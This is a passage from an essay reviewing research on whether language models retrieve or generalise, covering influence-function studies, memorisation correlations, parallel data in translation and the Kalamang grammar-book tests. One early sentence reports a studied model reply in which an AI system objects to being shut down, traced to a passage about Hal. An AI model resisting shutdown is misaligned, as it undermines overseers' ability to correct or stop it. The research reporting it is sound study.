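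On that point the small and large models differed greatly. One question asked how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, an influential passage came from a lawsuit about the clips on a lift cable. For the largest, it was an explanation of how to average the number of friends in a group. When the researchers gave the models part of a search algorithm with meaningless variable names, the smallest was influenced by text repeating the letters A, B and C, while the largest drew on a working version of the algorithm in another programming language. For a reply in which an AI system objects to being shut down, the top passage for the largest model came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the crew must leave the computer Hal behind. (The researchers chose some of these examples from a little way down the rankings because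 they were interesting, so they are not all typical.)

The same change with model size appeared across languages. The researchers took the ten English passages that most influenced each model's answers to two English queries, translated the queries and answers into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the original English passages again. Their influence almost vanished in the smallest model but grew with model size. A large model's Korean answer can therefore depend on English documents that share no wording with it. This would have to be true if the model searched for an answer and translated it as the last step, but it is equally what one would expect if the model learned content in a form common to several languages.

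The influence of training passages depended heavily on their word order. For the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", passages had a strong influence only if the name came after the description of the office. When the name came first, removing the description did not change their influence, so the remaining influence came from the name, not its connection with the office.

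Translation showed the same effect. The passages that most influenced an English-to-Mandarin translation mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first cut the influence at least tenfold, although in the one example they print, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. A bilingual list would work in both directions, as would an understanding that two sentences mean the same thing, so these scores look more like the product of learning what tends to come next. The researchers warn, though, that their method might miss a connection that forms over the course of training.

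### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to ask whether models reassemble answers they have already seen. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as $(7-4) \times 7$, and the larger also solved linear equations. Ranking the whole training text for even one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers scored a sample of five million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens.

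They then searched each question's 500 most influential passages for its answer. For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For mathematical questions, they found it 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

The factual result is good evidence for something like retrieval. The passages containing the answers were often in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. A model that learns a fact from a Portuguese page and gives it in English comes close to what the search claim describes, at least for single facts.

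The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because an answer can only be influential if it is in the sample. A keyword search of part of the sample found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in passages outside the top 500. For the slope and equation questions, the only kinds the larger model answered, it found just three steps. The sample may therefore have contained almost no answers to the larger model's questions. The smaller model's arithmetic is better evidence, because the sample did contain steps of those answers and the model apparently made little use of them.

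The mathematical answers depended instead on what Ruis and colleagues call procedural knowledge: text that shows how to obtain a solution, by stating a method or by applying it to other numbers. One influential document was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, which calculates

$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}.$$

This document shows how to calculate the slope between (3, 5) and (7, 13), though it contains neither those four numbers nor the answer, 2. Documents with the slope method appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. The researchers identified only 20 such documents in all, so the same ones kept appearing for different questions.

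The overall rankings fit this. Passages that were influential for one slope question tended to be influential for the others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such connection. The connection was also mostly absent for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Shared wording therefore does not explain the pattern, though the layout of the written steps explains some of it.

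Relative to the amount of information in the answer, each document mattered less for reasoning than for facts. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning, which goes against the idea that a looked-up answer should depend on a few documents and a learned rule on many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also say the result may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated question was unrelated to it. Either way, the number of influential documents is a poor guide to whether a model looked something up.

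Ruis and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves, which is that the models may look up their mathematical answers in rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant, and because the same documents mattered repeatedly for questions of the same kind. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare pages for something as common as $7 - 4$. This last argument seems right for small sums, but it wouldn't apply to harder problems, where the worked solution may well be rare.

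### Do translations follow the phrase counts?

Neither study tested translation on any scale. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) did so in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, using the Pythia models, whose full training text of about 207 billion tokens is public. They compared translation with trivia questions, school mathematics problems, and a broad set of exam questions called MMLU.

Their method starts from examples of a task with correct answers. A program cuts each question and answer into n-grams and keeps the pairs whose meanings are close, according to a separate model. In translation, "guten Morgen" and "good morning" would be such a pair. The researchers then counted how many training documents contained both halves of each pair. If $s^x$ is the phrase in the question, $s^y$ the phrase in the answer, and $C$ a count in the training text, the estimated chance of the second phrase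 given the first is

$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)}.$$

If "guten Morgen" occurred 1,000 times and 50 documents also contained "good morning", the ratio would be 0.05. The researchers also computed the probability that the model gave to each answer phrase and checked whether the phrases ranked in the same order by both measures. They call this rank correlation "distributional memorisation". It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

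The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, above 0.35, and rose with model size. It was weaker for MMLU and fell with model size. It was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics, yet the models translated better from languages with more matched pairs in the training text. Larger models produced more phrase pairs that no training document contained.

More bilingual material evidently helped, but how often a pair of phrases occurred did not predict how readily the model would use it. This counts against the idea that a model translates by recalling the most common phrase pairs. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the models transfer translation skill between languages.

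The study's broader conclusion, that models rely on memorisation for facts and generalisation for reasoning, is weaker. *Too Big to Think* (2025), a paper on memorisation and model size, repeats it with little qualification. But the original study defines generalisation as the opposite of the correlation, so a model that guessed at random would also appear to generalise. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems, which leaves little successful reasoning to explain.

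Two further experiments support the same conclusion as the correlations. Wang and colleagues estimated influence with a simpler method, which compares the slopes for a training document and a test question at several stages of training. Documents with matched pairs had the most influence on trivia answers and the least on translations. The researchers also had another model reword the instructions to be more or less like the training text. The instruction-trained version of OLMo got 29% of trivia questions right with the familiar wording and 10% with the unfamiliar one. In mathematics it did better with the unfamiliar wording, but by less than two percentage points.

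### Does influence amount to retrieval?

Shalizi uses influence functions as his first argument that generative AI is information retrieval. He points out that, with the right tools and access, we can measure how much each training document influenced each response, and he illustrates this with the passage about Hal. In an earlier blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he gives the example of someone who uses a model to write a job application. In his view, the model puts that person in touch with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier applications, much as a card catalogue connects a reader with other people's books.

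The output of anything that learns depends on its data. If a statistician fits a straight line to the heights and weights of a hundred people, each person influences the line, and the formula above will calculate that influence. The line also predicts a weight for a height that nobody in the sample had, and few people would call that prediction retrieved. Similarly, the training sums of the network that learned to add modulo 113 influence its answers to sums that were not in its training data. Since nearly every trained system would show some influence, finding it in a language model does not establish that the model retrieves.

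Shalizi would probably accept much of this. He says that models produce things they could never have memorised, and he explains their answers to new prompts by smoothing, in which a model treats different-looking contexts as similar and responds accordingly. This is close to the fitted line. His "retrieval" is so much broader than the search claim that part of the dispute is about what the word means. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, says there is "no clear demarcation between memorization and generalization".

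An experiment could still test whether models retrieve answers or learn a procedure for a given kind of question. For the slope between (3, 5) and (7, 13), researchers would train one model without any document that gives the answer to this problem, and another without any document that shows how to calculate a slope. If models retrieve answers, the first should fail on this problem but still solve others whose answers remain in its training text, and the second should keep most of its answers. If models learn the procedure, the first should lose little accuracy and the second should get worse at slopes in general. The results of Ruis and colleagues suggest the latter outcome, but they estimated the documents' influence rather than retraining models without them. The experiment could not distinguish the two views for a fact like the year a library opened, because no rule yields the date and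 the model would need a source under either view.

The model may retrieve the slope formula and fill in the numbers, as a defender of the search claim could say. It would then be using a source to work out something that the source does not contain, which goes beyond the changes of expression that the search claim allows.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers found influence functions to be a poor match for actual retraining. They therefore used a milder test, in which the finished model trains a little more on one document, with a penalty for moving far from its existing weights and predictions. Their estimates did well on that test, but they describe only small changes around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the sudden change in the network that learned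 to add. This is a serious limitation here because the method may miss the stage at which a model goes from storing answers to using a rule.

*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) also warns that such estimates may become fragile in very deep networks. In the rankings by Grosse and colleagues, passages whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant. The researchers set these passages aside but could not tell whether their influence was an error or a real effect.

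Ruis and colleagues ran one retraining test, on the smaller data set used to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model. Removing the documents that the method ranked as influential lowered the model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. So the highly ranked documents do matter, at least in fine-tuning. But the main results of both studies cover only pretraining, not what the models learned in later stages.

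More recent experiments avoid the problem by controlling what goes into training. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models first on abstract, structured data and then on ordinary language, program code or mathematics. The early training improved what the models learned later. The abstract data contains no facts or passages that a model could paste into an answer, so copying from it cannot explain the improvement.

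A model trained on procedural data may not have learned a procedure from it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) raises the possibility that such training only brings the weights to a better overall size before the main training starts. But the paper also found that particular kinds of abstract data improved particular reasoning abilities, which a general adjustment of the weights would not easily explain.

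## Where does the ability to translate come from?

The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that paired text helps a model translate. If models only search and copy, it would help because the model stores the pairs and looks them up. Engineers built programs that work this way long before large language models existed, and the limits of those programs help in judging this explanation.

### Programs that translate by searching

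A translation memory is a database where professional translators store each sentence they have translated, along with its translation. When a similar sentence comes up, the program displays the closest match. Suppose the database contains "She sold the old house" with the German "Sie verkaufte das alte Haus", and the new sentence is "She sold the old car". Four of the five words match, so the program displays the German sentence and marks "house" as the difference. The program only searches, so the translator has to do the translating and change *Haus* to *Auto*.

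In 1984 the Japanese computer scientist Makoto Nagao proposed that a machine should also adapt the stored translation to fit the new sentence. His method, now known as example-based translation, uses a thesaurus to find the stored sentence most like the new one, then swaps translations of the words that differ into the stored translation. In Nagao's illustration, the stored sentences are "A man eats vegetables" and "Acid eats metal", which take different verbs in Japanese. "He eats potatoes" gets the verb for eating, because potatoes are close to vegetables in the thesaurus, and "Sulphuric acid eats iron" gets the verb for corroding.

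This method correctly translates "She sold the old car" as "Sie verkaufte das alte Auto", but it fails on "She sold the old door". Replacing *Haus* with *Tür* gives "das alte Tür", but *Tür* is feminine, so the correct phrase is "die alte Tür". Both fragments are correct German on their own, and the error comes from combining them.

Phrase-based statistical translation, which Google Translate used until 2016, repairs many joins of this kind. The program goes through millions of sentence pairs and counts how often each run of words in one language lines up with each run in the other. To translate an English sentence, it cuts the sentence into phrases $e_i$ and looks for the German phrases $g_i$, forming a sentence $g$, that give the highest value of

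$$P(g)\prod_i \phi(e_i \mid g_i).$$

Here $\phi$ comes from the phrase counts, and $P(g)$ from a table of how often short runs of German words occur. Real systems also penalised moving phrases around. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.6 for "sold the old" given "verkaufte das alte" and 0.5 given "verkaufte die alte". The phrase counts alone then give the wrong article, "das", the higher score. But if "die alte Tür" is a thousand times as probable as "das alte Tür" in the German table, the correct sentence scores over 800 times higher overall.

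The repair works only over short distances. In "She has sold the old door to a neighbour from Hamburg", German puts *verkauft* ("sold") at the end, with eight words between it and *hat* ("has"). The tables usually covered runs of about five words, so they could not connect the two. The program learned how to join its fragments from German text with no English beside it.

A later system, kNN-MT, adds a search to a neural translator, a network trained on sentence pairs. Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues introduced it in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2020), adapting kNN-LM, which uses similar stored positions to help predict the next word. kNN-MT builds its store from a collection of sentence pairs. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) explains that each entry represents the source sentence together with the translation so far, and that closer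 entries count for more in the prediction.

The search improved a leading German–English translation model by 1.5 points on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many sequences of up to four words it shares with a human one. The improvement averaged 9.2 points when Khandelwal and colleagues gave a general translation model a store of text from the specialised field it was translating.

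Looking things up clearly helps with unfamiliar terminology, but it doesn't change most words. *Towards Faster k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 67% and 84% of tokens came out the same with or without the search. *Fast Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original system was about a hundred times slower than an ordinary neural translator. Like kNN-LM, the system also depends on a network that has already learned the task.

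### Translation that nobody had asked for

Unlike these systems, GPT-2 did not begin with text that someone had deliberately paired. Its developers had tried to remove non-English pages from its training text, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. In 2019 they reported that it scored 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. Those are poor scores, but better than they expected from so little French.

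A year later, about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were in languages other than English. With some example translations in the prompt, the model scored 32.6 into French and 39.2 into English. Without examples, it could be erratic. *Translation in the Wild* (Balashov, 2025) describes a case in which someone asked GPT-3 to translate a French sentence and it carried on in French. Still, because its developers had trained it only to continue text, many people took its translations as a sign that scale alone could produce new abilities.

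A less mysterious explanation would be that the web is full of translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) checked this for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights and a training text of 780 billion tokens. The researchers divided the text into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens and ran a program that labelled the language of every token. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, meaning that they contained unbroken stretches of both English and another language.

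Bilingual text does not always contain translations. The researchers read 100 English–French pieces, of which 20 contained translations and another 20 had related content, such as a summary in the other language. Most of the rest contained foreign titles and names, people switching languages in conversation, or unrelated text in the two languages on the same page.

To count translations in the whole collection, the researchers split the bilingual pieces into sentences and used a separate model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. That model produces similar lists for sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so a program could pair each sentence with its nearest counterpart. The program found over 30 million pairs across all 44 languages in the study, with thousands for the rarest languages and over a million for the most common.

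PaLM's developers had unintentionally included good translation pairs in its training data. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary French–English translator on 3.3 million of these pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

Some of what PaLM learned from the translations in its training data may have been how to recognise the task. Translations on the web often follow a label such as "Français:". When the researchers gave no examples and used labels in the target language instead of English, PaLM's translations out of English improved by 14 points on chrF, a measure like BLEU that compares characters. They improved mainly because 97% of the answers were in the right language, up from 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference.

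These counts can't show that PaLM learned to translate from the pairs. Languages with more text of their own also had more pairs (the correlation was 0.94), so either the text or the pairs could explain why PaLM translates French better than Gujarati. Separating the two effects required training models without the pairs.

### Taking the pairs away

Briakou and colleagues did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They first replaced the pieces containing translations with other bilingual text, then replaced all bilingual text with pieces in one foreign language each, and finally used only English. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt:

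| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without the translations, the small model lost 59% of its score and the larger one lost less than 8%. With five examples in the prompt, the larger model's score fell somewhat more, from 30.4 to 27.4. So translation pairs matter at both sizes, but a model with 8 billion weights can still translate after seeing almost none.

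The "English only" score is the oddest number here. Briakou and colleagues suggest that some foreign text got past their filters and that the model relied on words that look alike across languages, since this ability did not extend to languages in other alphabets. The same leakage affects the other rows, because the filters looked for whole translated sentences and would have kept an English page explaining that *Hund* means "dog". Such leakage is hard to avoid. The developers of the model in *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) did not deliberately include parallel text but still found small amounts in their data.

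Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, asked which kind of bilingual text models need to learn to translate, and whether other abilities also depend on bilingual text. They trained models of 1.35 billion weights from scratch, each on English and one of French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents were bilingual. Of those, 14% were translations, such as thesis abstracts, dictionary pages and Airbnb listings, or roughly 0.3% of the training text. Another 72% mixed languages without translating, as people do on forums, and the rest combined them by accident.

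The researchers removed all the bilingual documents and then put back one kind at a time. They tested translation and two tasks in which the model reads a passage and answers a question. In XQuAD, the question and answer are both in a different language from the passage, while in MLQA only the question is. The last column shows results for a test entirely in French, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

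| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD (% correct) | MLQA (% correct) | French continuations (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 38.0 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 | 38.5 |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 | 38.4 |
| Only mixed-language text put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 37.9 |

Removing bilingual documents from the training data cuts translation performance by more than half, and adding back a small proportion of translated documents restores nearly all of it. Performance on the other tasks barely changes. This is weak evidence for some of the tests, because the models were close to guessing on them. They got 23% to 25% of a set of German science questions right, and those questions usually have four options. The MLQA result is more convincing, because a model has to connect a question in one language with a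 passage in another, and the models did this equally well with and without bilingual documents.

Part of the drop in translation came from answering in the wrong language, which has little to do with knowing what words mean. When asked for German, the model without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the ordinary model. It mostly produced English instead. Even its German answers scored only 7.7 BLEU, against 17.4 for the ordinary model. They kept the gist but lost detail. One translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" with *Familie* ("family") in place of the word for kids, and another left out "immediately". BLEU counts matching words, so it penalizes such paraphrases heavily and may understate how much of the meaning the model captured.

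The models' internal numbers support this. Shao and colleagues checked how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language, in the middle layer of the network, was its translation. It was 93.7% of the time in the ordinary model and 92.5% in the model trained without bilingual documents. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%, and it fell further in an earlier layer. The model trained without bilingual documents had therefore learned which sentences mean the same thing with hardly any translations to learn from, but it matched words less accurately.

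All three foreign languages in the study use the Latin alphabet and share many names and word roots with English. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the sentence matching would also work for Chinese or Arabic.

### Learning from pairs and learning from separate texts

Balashov, a philosopher who works on translation, calls the two sources of learning that these results suggest "local" and "global". Local learning uses two languages that appear together in the text that a model processes at once, such as an English sentence followed by its Chinese translation. Global learning uses texts that never appear together. For example, an English article about climate change and a German one about *Klimawandel* mention the same places, dates and temperatures, and a model can predict both more accurately if it represents them similarly.

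On Balashov's account, translated texts and texts in single languages each help the model learn from the other. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of documents, and a batch may contain a paragraph with its translation among many texts in single languages. The translated paragraph gives the model a few exact correspondences between the languages, which make it easier to line up the separate texts. This in turn makes the next translated paragraph easier to learn from.

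In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) had run something very close to a direct test. They trained models of 1.1 billion weights mostly on English, and added sentence pairs in English and either Indonesian or Chinese. In one version, each sentence stood beside its translation. In another, the researchers shuffled the English sentences so that each foreign sentence stood beside an unrelated English one. The models received the same sentences, and only the position differed. A third version included the foreign sentences without their English counterparts. With five examples in the prompt, the BLEU scores were:

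| Added training text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Foreign sentences only | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Both halves, shuffled | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Both halves, side by side | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |

At this size, local learning works far better than global learning. The model did learn some Indonesian-to-English translation globally, but much of this learning happened even when the matching English sentences were absent, so the model was not simply matching sentences to their counterparts. Scattered text was nearly useless for learning to translate into Indonesian or Chinese.

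The researchers trained each version only once. They also measured common-sense reasoning, where placing the pairs side by side rather than shuffling them raised the Indonesian score from 51.4% to 54.0% and left the Chinese score practically unchanged. Both Indonesian tests offer two options, so these models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Two other findings are hard to explain if the models store a phrase book in their weights. Models that saw the pairs in only one direction, at the end of training, scored over 40 BLEU from English into Indonesian and close to zero in reverse. When the pairs came at the start of training, the models lost the ability to translate once the pairs ran out. The models seem to have learned a habit of continuing text in a certain way, which later training text could overwrite.

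Balashov predicts that larger models will depend less on pairs, because they are better at global learning. The results of Briakou and colleagues support this, although two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. He also expects models to translate between languages that never appeared side by side in training. Success at this would be weaker evidence than it seems, since a model could go from Gujarati to English and from English to Swahili using two sets of stored pairs.

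He proposes other tests. Researchers could continue training a model on a new pair of languages, once with all the translations removed and once with only translations, and compare what it can do. Or they could give a model a Catalan paragraph to translate along with the same paragraph in Spanish, its sentences shuffled and unlabelled. If the Spanish improves the translation, the model must have matched the sentences by meaning.

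In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) have since run a version of the first test with Xhosa, a South African language that models know poorly. They trained two finished models further on 100 million tokens of either Xhosa–English sentence pairs or unpaired text that was mostly Xhosa. The pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from Xhosa into English from 16.8 to 24.9 BLEU, and the unpaired text raised it to 24.8, a gain 99% as large. For a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, the gain from unpaired text was 73% as large as the gain from pairs.

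This seems to contradict Shao and Qorib's results, but the models were at different stages of training. Llama could already translate many languages, and apparently needed only to get better at Xhosa. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that pairs may be necessary earlier, when a model is forming the representations that its languages share. Their method may also be a problem, because they left the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. Balashov had warned against using this shortcut for this purpose because it might create a separate way of learning to translate.

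The same researchers also looked at which pairs of languages a model translates well. They found that a simple sum predicts most of the scores:

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\alpha_S$ depends only on the source language and $\beta_T$ only on the target. It accounts for 93% of the variation in Llama's scores and 88% in those of another model, Aya-23-8B. If models relied on stored pairs for each combination, one would expect Turkish to Hebrew to do worse than the sum predicts, because few pages contain both. The catch is that a model could go through English here as well, and the supply of pairs with English follows the amount of text in each language.

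### Matching languages without any pairs

Before large language models, researchers built translation systems that were trained without any paired text, which showed that global learning is possible in principle.

Researchers started with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the words that appear around them. "Cat" ends up near "dog" and far from "Tuesday", and in French *chat* is near *chien* and far from *mardi*. If the two sets of words have roughly the same arrangement, a program can rotate one to line up with the other. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues did this using a small dictionary. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues did it without a dictionary.

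Their program first adjusts the rotation until a second network can no longer tell rotated vectors from those of the other language. It then takes words that are each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary, puts their vectors in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, and solves

$$\min_{W} \lVert WX - Y \rVert \quad \text{with} \quad W^{\top}W = I.$$

The condition on $W$ allows rotation and reflection but not stretching, so the distances between words stay the same. The program's first guess was right for about 82% of the English words it translated into Spanish, but for only about a third of those it translated into Chinese.

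Lample's group and another led by Mikel Artetxe moved from translating words to translating sentences in 2018. They relied on back-translation, which *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes as making artificial pairs by translating target-language text back into the source language. A bad first translator turns a real French sentence into clumsy English. The system then trains to recover the French from that English, and because the French is genuine, it learns to write proper French. As the translators improve, so do the artificial pairs. Artetxe and colleagues reached 15.6 BLEU from French into English this way, and 33.5 by 2019, close to three times GPT-2's score.

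Languages, or at least related ones, can therefore be aligned without translations. But Anders Søgaard and colleagues showed in 2018 that the method works poorly when the languages differ greatly in grammar or the two collections of text cover different topics, and that words spelled the same in both languages help a good deal. Balashov cites a similar result in which small GPT-2-style models trained on invented languages formed common representations only after the researchers added some shared words. In real text, numbers and names could serve as shared words.

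A more recent method, vec2vec, by Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025), translates between the vectors that different models assign to passages of text, again without matched examples. It is further evidence that separately trained systems can arrive at similar arrangements of meaning, although it matches models rather than languages. All these systems had an objective designed to bring two sets of vectors together, which a language model does not have. Their results therefore show that separate texts contain enough information, but not that a language model uses it.

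### What still has to come in pairs

PaLM had room to store every translation that Briakou and colleagues found in its training data. Thirty million pairs of about 60 tokens each, at three bits per token, take up less than a gigabyte. At 3.6 bits per weight, PaLM could hold about 240 gigabytes. Someone who believes that language models only search and copy can therefore argue that PaLM stored all of these translations.

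Copying would be of limited use for whole sentences. Qorib and colleagues checked that none of their test sentences were in the training text, so even the models that learned from pairs were translating sentences they had never seen. They had to do at least what a phrase-based system does when it combines fragments, including getting the gender of *Tür* right and putting *verkauft* at the end. Models can learn that from ordinary German text alone, as phrase-based systems did.

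Some translations cannot be worked out. The German title of the film *Home Alone* is *Kevin – Allein zu Haus*, and a model must have seen that title in its training data to know it. The two titles need not have appeared together, though, since a German page about a boy defending his house from burglars at Christmas would identify the film. For ordinary vocabulary, a small model can learn roughly which words correspond from separate texts in each language, and translated text makes the correspondence precise. Training on translations also seems to teach a model to recognize a request for one.

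Developers still have good reason to train on parallel texts. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on documents joined to their translations, and then in the standard way, improved both translation and general language understanding for the same amount of training. It is unknown how well a very large model would translate without any parallel texts, because the largest model in these removal experiments had 8 billion weights.

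## Can a model translate a language it has hardly seen?

Removing the translations from a model's training text requires training a new model each time. Researchers can get a similar effect without training a new model by picking a language that is almost absent from the training text. This is a hard test for the claim that models only search and copy, because the model has almost nothing in that language to find. If it can still translate the language, it must be using material in the prompt or what it has learned about languages in general.

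Researchers don't expect a model to translate an unknown language without help, so they put a dictionary, a grammar book or some translated sentences in the prompt. They can then remove these one at a time to see which the model was using.

### One book of Kalamang

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. The linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of it in 2022, and a year later Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the book to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The materials are the grammar, a list of about 3,800 words and phrases, and 400 further pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. The task is to translate 50 sentences in each direction.

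The usual score is chrF, which compares short runs of characters in the translation with those in a reference translation. If $P$ is the share of the translation's runs that occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation, then

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

A translation with $P = 0.5$ and $R = 0.6$ scores 0.58, which researchers usually write as 58.

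*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanzer's group scored 45.8 translating from English into Kalamang, although the models of the time could not take in the whole grammar book at once. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire book in its prompt, later scored 59.1. Gemini Team and Reid (2024) described this as similar to the level of a person who had learned from the same content.

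The comparison with the linguist is shaky. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test sentences were few, short and easy, and that the linguist could learn from them during the test. Google also asked the linguist, who was not fluent in Kalamang, to rate both Gemini's translations and their own.

It is much clearer that the model learned its Kalamang from the prompt. Aycock and colleagues gave a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the test sentences with no materials at all, and it scored 11.0 into Kalamang and 12.7 into English. With the book it scored 34.4 in both directions. (These scores use chrF++, a stricter version that also compares words and pairs of words, so they are not comparable with the figures above.)

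### Explanations or examples?

A grammar book explains how a language works and gives translated sentences as examples. One example in the Kalamang book begins *bal se sor=at na*. A gloss underneath gives the meaning of each piece: "dog", a marker meaning roughly "already", "fish" with an object ending, and "consume". A reader can see from the example alone that the object comes before the verb and takes the ending *-at*.

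Aycock and colleagues separated the two kinds of text by hand and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one kind at a time. They also tried the word list alone, and a prompt in which a program chose example sentences to suit each test sentence. These are the chrF++ scores:

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
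| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples chosen for each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The model translated into English as well with the book's examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. But most of that gap closed when the researchers formatted the examples neatly with their glosses, which raised the score to 33.7.

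The explanations did help when the model was given nothing else. But they quote many Kalamang words, and Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This overlap is enough to account for the scores, although they compared too few prompts to rule out a small benefit from the explanations themselves.

The researchers also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini given the whole book, but only 28.6 when translating into English.

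Results for other languages are similar. Shaw and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jonathan Hus and Antonios Anastasopoulos, who gave GPT-4 Turbo grammar books for 16 languages. In all but three cases, the model did better with only the dictionary and example sentences than with the full book. *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls the translations into English from that study "almost usable".

Shaw and colleagues suspected that explanations might matter more when the sentences to translate are unlike the examples. They tested this on Kanuri, which has millions of speakers in Central Africa but little text online. They scanned a printed grammar from 1981 that nobody had digitised, so it was not in the models' training text. One set of test sentences used ordinary dictionary words, and the other used health and humanitarian terms, which the grammar covered less well. Example sentences were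 again the most useful material, and the grammar was not enough without them, even for the specialised sentences. Native speakers judged that the models were better at conveying the meaning than at producing natural Kanuri.

### When the search runs over the prompt

These findings partly support the search claim, if the search runs over the prompt instead of the training text. The best score into Kalamang in the table came from a prompt of only 800 words. For each word of the test sentence, a program had picked the five example sentences that shared the longest sequence of letters with that word. This method is close to Nagao's example-based translation, with a language model adapting what the program finds. Models also made much better use of examples to imitate than of rules to apply, as a critic would expect.

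But the claim that language models only search and copy is about their training text, and Gemini's scores without the materials show that its training text was almost no use for translating Kalamang. Training had taught the model how to work with translated sentences even in a language it did not know.

Search also accounts for only part of the model's performance. A program that looked up each word in the dictionary scored 18.9 into Kalamang and 18.2 into English. Gemini, given the word list, scored about ten points higher in each direction. When translating into English, it could use its knowledge of English to arrange the words and supply the missing ones. The gain into Kalamang is harder to explain, because a word list doesn't show how to build sentences. Perhaps the model was better than the program at choosing between similar entries.

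### Manchu in cipher

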